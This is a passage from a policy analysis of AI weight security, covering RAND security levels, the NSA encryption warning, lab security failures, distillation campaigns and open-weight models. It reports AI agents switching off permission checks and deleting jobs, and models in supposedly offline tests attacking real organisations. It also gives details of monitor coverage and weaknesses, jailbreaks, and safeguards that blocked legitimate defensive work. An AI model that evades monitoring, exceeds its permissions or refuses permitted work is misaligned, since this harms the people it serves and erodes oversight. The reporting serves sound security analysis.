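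Because one supplier dominates, developers also depend on its schedule for new security features. These features take years to design, and the Task Force warns that a company can't influence a chip maker's plans once they are set. A developer that discovers in 2028 that it needs memory isolation controlled by the AI chip will have to choose among chips designed earlier. The Task Force is aiming for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, refers to a timeline of more than five years, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. The longer estimate is probably better for planning, since the Task Force's date is a target.

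### The encryption warning of December 2026

All of these protections except the walls and seals depend on cryptography that attackers can't break. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of military and intelligence systems to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency described discoveries by AI companies, alongside potential advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

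The NSA also issued a calmer statement that day with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the country's cybersecurity agency. They judged that the AI companies' progress did not yet put the cryptography in use at immediate, widespread risk. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies confirmed that American AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not identify which.

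Many people connected the NSA's warning with research Anthropic had published two days earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of Anthropic's four papers describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The other three papers support the security of such systems. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, on a kind of computer that doesn't exist yet. But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

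The NSA's advice gives some hints about that discovery. The agency still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that it allows an older set of algorithms on servers that can't yet run the new ones. The NSA would be unlikely to approve algorithms it believed attackers could already break, though it may have had no better stopgap for old servers.

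For model weights, the important point is that different kinds of cryptography do different jobs. The recommended algorithms below are those listed in UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*:

| Job | NSA's recommended algorithm | What an attacker could do by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored file | AES-256 | Read a stolen copy of the file |
| Agreeing on a key with a distant machine | ML-KEM-1024 | Recover keys from recorded traffic |
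| Signing software and attestation reports | ML-DSA-87 | Pose as an approved chip or forge approved software |
| Fingerprinting software | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Pass off altered software as the original |

No public information about the warning suggests that encrypted weight files have become readable. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The best known general quantum method would reduce the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. A company that already encrypts its weights with AES-256 has no reason to change the cipher.

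The company does have reason to check how it delivers the key. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Suppose a thief copies an encrypted weight file and records the exchange that sent its key from the key server to a chip. If that exchange relied on an older algorithm that someone later breaks, the thief can recover the key and then the weights, and the company can do nothing about the copy already taken. The model could still be useful for weapons work ten years later.

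An attacker who broke the signature algorithm used in attestation could forge the report that the key server checks before releasing the key, though the break wouldn't unlock a file by itself. A company can prevent this by moving to new signatures before anyone breaks the old ones, as long as its hardware allows the change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, and that equipment bought without the newer protection could be expensive to replace later.

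The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. This doesn't bind AI companies, but many of the chips they buy now could still be in use then. A developer that wants to rely on attestation for that long should ask the chip maker, before ordering, whether it can replace the signature algorithm in installed chips.

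## How companies' security falls short

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a security level meant to stop organised criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic's own documents support much of that judgement and show that some of its controls failed for months before anyone noticed.

### How good the evidence for the rating is

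The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has since researched how well the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, did not give a rating but said that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

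Anthropic reportedly objects that RAND carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection appears in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a short article on a small technology site. Neither Gupta nor the Reuters account includes it, so the claim calls for some caution.

If the objection is accurate, it weakens the rating. An outsider can read a company's publications, interview former staff and examine the systems that face the internet, but can't easily see who may approve access to the weights or how fast the company cancels a departing employee's passwords. A reviewer without access could rate a company too low by missing good controls, or too high by assuming the controls work as described. A rating as narrow as "at or just below SL3" is also hard to defend without an inspection.

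A single security level also leaves out a lot of detail. A company "just below SL3" could lack one control or dozens. It can also have some measures from SL4 and still fail SL3. Anthropic had preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth by 2025, and RAND first asks for hardware limits of this kind at SL4.

The objection barely weakens the more important part of the finding, that neither company can reliably stop a state. Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not.

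### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic protects its weights under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it activated when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The same month, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

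RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an attacker who has an employee's access. A standard that excludes the more sophisticated insiders may therefore fall short of SL3 by design, which fits the rating reported in December.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page risk report, says the company claims protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that chain together software flaws nobody else has found. Anthropic adds that no leading developer meets that higher standard. It lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, hardware security keys, and a list of the only programs that may run. It also blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether, say, the two-person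 rule has exceptions, although it is sensible to hide weaknesses from attackers.

Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than it requires of itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic keeps ASL-3 for its own models but recommends RAND's SL4 for everyone, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps a separate chapter for such recommendations. Anthropic is at least candid about this, but the recommendation isn't binding and Anthropic says nobody meets it, so it doesn't protect any weights.

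### Controls that failed unnoticed

From May 2025 to April 2026, all the outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. According to rud.is, roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had about 133 million exchanges with Claude this way. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

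In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They reached a restricted model through a supplier, one of the routes on RAND's list, but did not reach the weights.

The failure most relevant to weights was a failure to isolate models from the internet. Anthropic had run 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline, but in a handful of them an error gave the model internet access, and it attacked real organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the breaches went back to April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face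 break-in prompted it to check. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security specialists would call this sloppy. Anthropic called it a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The error was in an outside company's test environment, so it isn't direct evidence about the machines that hold the weights. But SL5 depends on isolated networks, and Anthropic believed for about three months that a set of machines was isolated when it wasn't. A company that relies on isolation has to keep testing it from both sides.

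### A delay that outsiders can't check

Anthropic has since told investors that it had postponed training a new base model to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November, the company's chief executive put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and said that no security incident had caused it.

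Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company is using the delay. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, or how many more a second, independent search would find.

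A sceptical commentator points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, he accepts that there was some delay.

Better outside checks have begun. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it has started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. People with such access could check whether the two-person rule is followed in practice, which RAND reportedly could not do. However, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.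 In addition, METR's expertise is in evaluating models, and inspecting a data centre for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could use takes different skills.

### What the other developers have promised

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for any model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified good enough controls for that level. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, so under that rule it needed controls that OpenAI had not yet specified in 2025. If the December rating is right, OpenAI was still no higher than SL3 three months later, whatever controls it had adopted.

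Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is the most explicit, because it matches capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with weapons or cyber attacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can automate such research. The low level for weapons makes some sense if the main worry is novices, who can't steal weights from Google. But SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal group, which could sell the stolen weights to novices.

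Meta and xAI promised less. Meta's 2025 framework calls for protecting its most dangerous models against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets Meta decide how much protection is practicable. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, committed that year to stopping a motivated attacker without state backing.

| Company | Commitment on weights | Attacker covered | Outside check |
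|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 for its most capable models | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the best state attackers | Evaluators with employee-like access since October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Security controls from High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has set a higher standard (2025) | No RAND class named | A promise of similar evaluators |
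| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on capability (2025) | From opportunistic professionals up to standard state operations | Auditor pledged under the White House accord |
| Meta | Protection as far as feasible and practicable (2025) | No RAND class named | Auditor pledged under the White House accord |
| xAI | Protection of critical model information (2025) | Motivated attackers without state backing | Auditor pledged under the White House accord |

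The accord is a voluntary agreement that all five companies, or their parent companies, signed in September 2026. None of the five companies promises protection against a state's top-priority operations. The three 2025 frameworks not backed by a tested rating show what each company intended but are poor evidence of its current security.

### AI agents as insiders

RAND's insider is a human employee, but AI agents with similar access now do much of the work inside these companies. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi infers from the August risk report that people no longer do most of the internal code reviews either.

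An AI agent could help a thief in several ways. It might follow instructions that somebody has hidden in text it reads, or it might accidentally create a security vulnerability. Its training might also have given it aims that nobody intended, and one of the risks Anthropic assesses is that a model could copy itself out of the company.

Agents are easier to control than employees in some respects. A company can record everything an agent does and set its permissions in software, and attackers can't coerce an agent by threatening its family. But a company can't vet an agent with a background check, and copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on thousands. The two-person rule also provides much less protection if both people ask the same model whether a request is legitimate.

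These advantages depend on the company keeping the records. An incident at Anthropic, described on rud.is, began when an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. One of these agents deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees on such clusters.

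Even logged work is monitored unevenly. In the most common agent programs, a monitoring model reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions, together with the prompts behind them. In other internal traffic where a model uses tools, it reads only 0.2%. If the monitor picked actions independently, the chance that it had seen at least one of an agent's actions would reach 50% by the third action in the common programs, but only after about 350 actions in the other traffic.

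The monitor also has to recognise real problems. A later filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

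Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It plans this, along with what it calls "moonshot R&D for security", for when its models can greatly accelerate AI research. thezvi thinks Anthropic is not close to completing the full list of measures it plans for that point. Agents had access to a very sensitive cluster before the logging was in place.

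### What slows the work

These companies could not reach SL5 quickly just by spending more money. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and limit employees' access, and that this could slow model development.

If, for illustration, such measures slowed a company's research by 20%, it would lose about 2.4 months of progress a year. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that accepted the slowdown alone would lose a three-month lead in 15 months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to postpone its next training run. The best argument for making security compulsory is that no American company would fall behind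 the others if all of them had to accept the same slowdown.

They would still lose ground to Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts six to 12 months behind. But a successful theft could wipe out that lead at once. With a nine-month lead, giving up 2.4 months in a year would be worthwhile if it cut that year's chance of theft by more than about 27 percentage points. This calculation assumes that a theft would erase the whole lead, and it ignores all other effects. If it included the risk that stolen weights would help someone build a weapon, a smaller reduction in the chance of theft would justify the slowdown.

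The direct costs are harder to estimate from outside. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, and warns that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors may accept a six-week delay more easily than a year-long one.

A company can't solve the problem of staff vetting by spending more. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that hostile applicants could get jobs under false identities, and that outsiders could pressure employees to hand over sensitive information. Without a government's files, an employer has little chance of exposing an identity that a foreign intelligence service has built over years.

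The companies also lack the government's information about attacks. Rosen argues that they need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Without these, a security team has to guess which flaws foreign intelligence services know about and which suppliers they have compromised. It may then spend heavily on one defence and miss the route an attacker is already using. Anthropic says protecting weights requires continued cooperation between companies and governments.

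### The gap between the dates

RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months, so a company that started work on it in December 2026 should reach it by the end of 2027, or sooner if it was already close. SL5 would follow in 2028 or 2029 under the SL5 Task Force's target, or after mid-2031 under the longer estimate in *AI Security Priorities*.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If SL5 arrived at the end of 2029, OpenAI would have had such a system for 21 months without that level of security. On the longer timeline, the gap would exceed three years. There would be no gap only if SL5 arrived in the first weeks of 2028. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research. According to the December reviews, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached SL4.

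Someone who steals an ordinary model to help build weapons has to find people who can remove its safeguards and restore any knowledge the developer filtered out. A stolen automated researcher might do much of this itself, and then improve other models as well.

Both dates are targets, and either could slip. A developer can also close the gap by holding back the model until the security is ready, as Anthropic is doing on a small scale. Closing a 21-month gap this way would take a delay about 15 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. No company has offered a delay close to that length, and competition makes it hard to imagine one doing so alone.

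### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union regulate the security of advanced models, but none requires companies to reach a particular RAND security level.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company could in principle comply by setting itself a modest one and meeting it. The reporting rule is weaker still, because developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

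thezvi worries about paperwork written to satisfy the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and run themselves by another. There can be innocent reasons for two documents, since a company that faces fines for breaking a promise will word it carefully. But it does mean that the more ambitious promises may not be the ones the state can enforce.

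New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, which is roughly the range SL3 covers. Whether a company can exclude sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, depends on how capable an insider the code is meant to cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

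*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would go further. Companies would have to assess their security before training or internally using a new leading model, and Mathur reports that regulators could block them if the risk was unacceptable. Before training is the right time to check how well weights are protected, because checkpoints are worth stealing long before the model is public. The proposal would still need a security standard, and the most obvious candidate is RAND's set of 262 controls for SL3.

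### Whether SL5 is attainable

Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 doubted that any system could seriously hinder a determined state, and Anthropic gives three reasons to expect defence to get harder. Its weights spread to more machines as it rents computing power from more suppliers, some with less mature security than others. Attackers gain capable models faster than defenders can improve their systems. Each time a company blocks another way to misuse its models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

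These are strong reasons to doubt that a company could protect a model at SL5 while serving it to 100 million people from rented data centres. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could protect only the model a state would most want to steal, by keeping it in the kind of tightly restricted facility that RAND thinks could reach SL5 now. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies would be willing to keep their best model out of their main products. This is plausible, since Anthropic's August risk report mentions a model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it intends to use only internally. But keeping the best model internal would not help much if the weaker model that the company sells is already useful enough for weapons work to be dangerous.

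Others think the goal is attainable but beyond private companies. Nevo wants a sprint with government money, sites and screening powers, and Rosen and Neuberger also want a larger role for the state. They argue that only governments have the necessary intelligence and investigative powers. A sprint would also force an early decision about which models deserve that much protection. But it would make a few government sites very attractive targets, and governments have lost secrets of their own. Trying pilot sites is much easier to justify than committing tens of billions of dollars before anyone has attacked a pilot site in a realistic test.

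A third group fears that compulsory security would harm competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's proposals, arguing that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would shut out everyone else, Freedom Bunker reports. He was objecting to the whole plan, but his point about smaller companies applies to weight security, because much of its cost is fixed. A programme costing $100 million a year (an illustrative figure) would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but 20% of the revenue of one with $500 million. A law could reduce this problem by covering only models above a threshold of dangerous capability, or by letting smaller developers rent space in secure facilities. It could not eliminate the problem, because a small company with a very dangerous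 model needs the same protection as a large one.

The conflict with openness is more fundamental. In July 2026, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never advocated one, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

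The two sides disagree mainly about that qualification. A developer can't guard a file while letting anyone download it, so a law that required SL3 for every model above some threshold would forbid publishing those models, even if it never mentioned open weights. Supporters of open models are right to see this as a restriction on them. Whether it is justified depends on where the threshold lies and how certain it is that a model has crossed it. The companies' own thresholds for biological weapons still rest largely on judgement.

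## Getting the capability without stealing the weights

Even if a company stopped every jailbreak and kept its weights secure, people who wanted help with a weapon could turn to another model, if one were good enough. A rival can train such a model partly on the guarded model's answers, and anyone can download a model whose developer has published the weights. If a comparable open model follows within a few months, the two defences do little more than delay access to the capability by those months.

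### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

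In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher labels a photograph and gives 0.7 to "wolf", 0.25 to "dog" and almost nothing to "bus", the student learns both the right label and that wolves look like dogs. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT usually sees only the finished text, so a rival has to collect many answers and use them as ordinary training examples.

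Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. It lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but the developer still needs chips, engineers and a model of its own to improve. Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the original model's answers, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem step by step. The developer doesn't get information its queries don't draw out, and it mostly doesn't copy the original model's safeguards, because it has no reason to train on refusals.

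Distillation is therefore probably a bigger concern for cyber weapons than for biological ones. A commercial model has to answer many coding questions, whereas the classifiers on Claude Fable block most biology research tasks, so a rival can't easily collect those answers. However, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that harmless-looking outputs of a safeguarded model can make an open model better at dangerous tasks.

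### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

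The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies say the six firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The skills they list include coding, mathematics, legal work and tool use. The firms reached the models through resellers that hide a customer's location, as did the scientists whom Anthropic caught using Claude covertly.

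The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement, which is harder to accept. Toner had testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and gave at least as much weight to other factors, including their own innovations. Leading models train on trillions of words, so a few billion distilled tokens are roughly a thousandth of the total. A small set of good examples can still matter a lot late in training, when a model learns how to use what it knows. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, which is little to build a strategy on unless the company took far more from others.

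Some of the agencies' details also need explaining, given when the models were released. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but then the agencies' dates would be wrong. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so this data could have affected only the last few weeks of K3's training.

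None of the firms gave a substantive reply in the first days. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It also said that distillation was common practice in both countries, which is true but doesn't show that these firms didn't do it. When American officials made a similar charge about K3 in July, researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of public evidence.

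There is strong evidence that several of these firms distilled American models, but weak evidence that they depended on it. By blocking distillation, American companies could therefore do only a limited amount to slow the development of open models that could be misused for weapons.

Blocking distillation can also harm legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies want companies to verify customers' identities more strictly and look for accounts that run around the clock. They also suggest sending suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. A laboratory that runs an automated analysis overnight could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why.

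### How closely open models follow

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous estimate. The capability gap was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

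The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. It has shrunk on these tests but grown slightly on Epoch's general index, so there is no single trend to extrapolate.

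AISI warns against applying its figure to other fields, and other results support the warning. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Yet Moonshot says K3 outperformed Fable 5, a model barely a month older, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Public tests may also overstate what open models can do if developers train them with those tests in mind.

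Nobody appears to have published a good estimate for biology, where one would be most useful, and the best available evidence is indirect. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI's earlier model o3 already outperformed most virology experts at troubleshooting. If biology followed the general pattern, the best open models would now be at least that good.

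The lag in virology could be longer or shorter than the pattern suggests. It would be longer if a developer concentrated on coding and neglected virology. But most of the relevant biology is in public literature that every developer can train on, which would shorten it. CAISI or AISI could largely settle the question by giving open and closed models the same virology questions and publishing the scores by release date.

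If open models now match the biology skills of mid-2025 models, the laboratory trial run that summer becomes more relevant to them, because its participants also used models without classifiers. The trial found no significant result, which is limited reassurance about the models anyone can now download.

### Open models without working safeguards

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found that it refused none of the cyber or biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the model as only a few months behind the leaders in capability but far behind in safety.

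Zero refusals is a poor result, but more refusals would not have stopped a determined attacker, because anyone with the weights can remove them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions altered in this way, so a novice may be able to choose an altered model instead of making one. Refusals still help on Z.ai's own website, where users can't access the weights, and against people who would give up after one refusal.

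Open models can also offer dangerous help without being asked. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 over a week. According to CBS News, the model then kept producing dangerous material without further prompting and offered the tester plans for attacks. Those plans may have been wrong, even if they were fluent. Still, the developer of a closed model could have noticed such a conversation and closed the account, whereas Moonshot could not see the conversation if the model were running on someone else's machine.

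### What a few months are worth

Let L be the number of months before an open model matches a guarded one at some dangerous task, and D the number of months defenders need to prepare for that task. Suppose that defenders begin as soon as the guarded model exists. Without any protection, attackers can exploit the new capability for D months before the defences are ready. With perfect protection, they have to wait for the open model, so the exposed period is

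max(0, D − L)

| Time defenders need | Exposed with no protection | Exposed if L is 4 months | Exposed if L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | none | none |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

A short delay helps most where defenders can act quickly. A software company that gets early access to a strong model can find and fix many flaws in its software within three months, although its customers may take longer to install the fixes. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag in cyber skills leaves defenders less time to prepare. In biology, preparing might mean expanding vaccine production or improving disease surveillance, which takes years, so a four-month delay would shorten the exposed period by only about a tenth.

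The delay also works differently for a single dangerous skill than for a contest where both sides keep improving. In cybersecurity, each new guarded model can give defenders another few months with better tools than most attackers have. But once an open model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, guarding closed models no longer keeps that help from anyone. Guarding them is then useful only for what they can do beyond that.

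Imperfect protection delays attackers for less time. If a universal jailbreak becomes public after one month and the developer doesn't fix it, attackers wait one month instead of L, the time open models take to catch up. Theft also ends the wait for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief publishes the weights. A short L reduces what a theft can add. A hardware cap that made stealing a model take a year would prevent most of the extra misuse if open models caught up in seven months, but not if they took five years to catch up in biology.

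L could be longer than the measured lags suggest if developers of open models filtered dangerous biology out of their training data. Their models might then match the leaders at coding but stay years behind in virology until someone restored the missing knowledge. Developers could also delay releasing their most capable models, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it postponed gpt-oss for more safety testing.

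Both measures depend on the least careful developer. If five companies each had a dangerous model they could publish, and each independently withheld it with probability 0.8, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Assuming independence is again a simplification, since one government could order several of them to withhold their models.

The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, but this is less of a barrier than it seems because an attacker can pay a hosting company by the token. Fortune (2026) lists prices per million output tokens of $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 for Fable. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $150 from K3 and less than $9 from DeepSeek V4. Hosting companies are a sensible place for safeguards because they can add classifiers and monitor for misuse. An attacker can avoid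 those safeguards by renting chips instead, but this costs more and takes more technical work.

### The case for publishing weights

In a letter signed in July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to ban the models. They argued that open models widen access to AI and let more people find and fix weaknesses. They added that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

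After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, the company's staff wanted to take apart the code used in the attack. CBS News reports that the safeguards on leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open models. Vetted access to a closed model might have solved the problem, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply. It can run an open model on its own machines without anyone's permission, and no supplier can withdraw it.

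Publishing weights also helps researchers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of what is known about how safeguards fail under fine-tuning comes from experiments on published weights, including those of Meta's Llama models.

Amodei, whose company did not sign, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. His view is more persuasive for safeguards that operate outside the model, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them. A developer also can't correct a model once its weights are published. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than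 3 million times a month.

The companies' argument is strongest in cybersecurity. If attackers and defenders have the same model, defenders can use it to find and repair a flaw, which protects every user of the program. The closest equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software update. The argument for publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws therefore does not extend to one that is good at virology, and a developer could try to separate the two capabilities.

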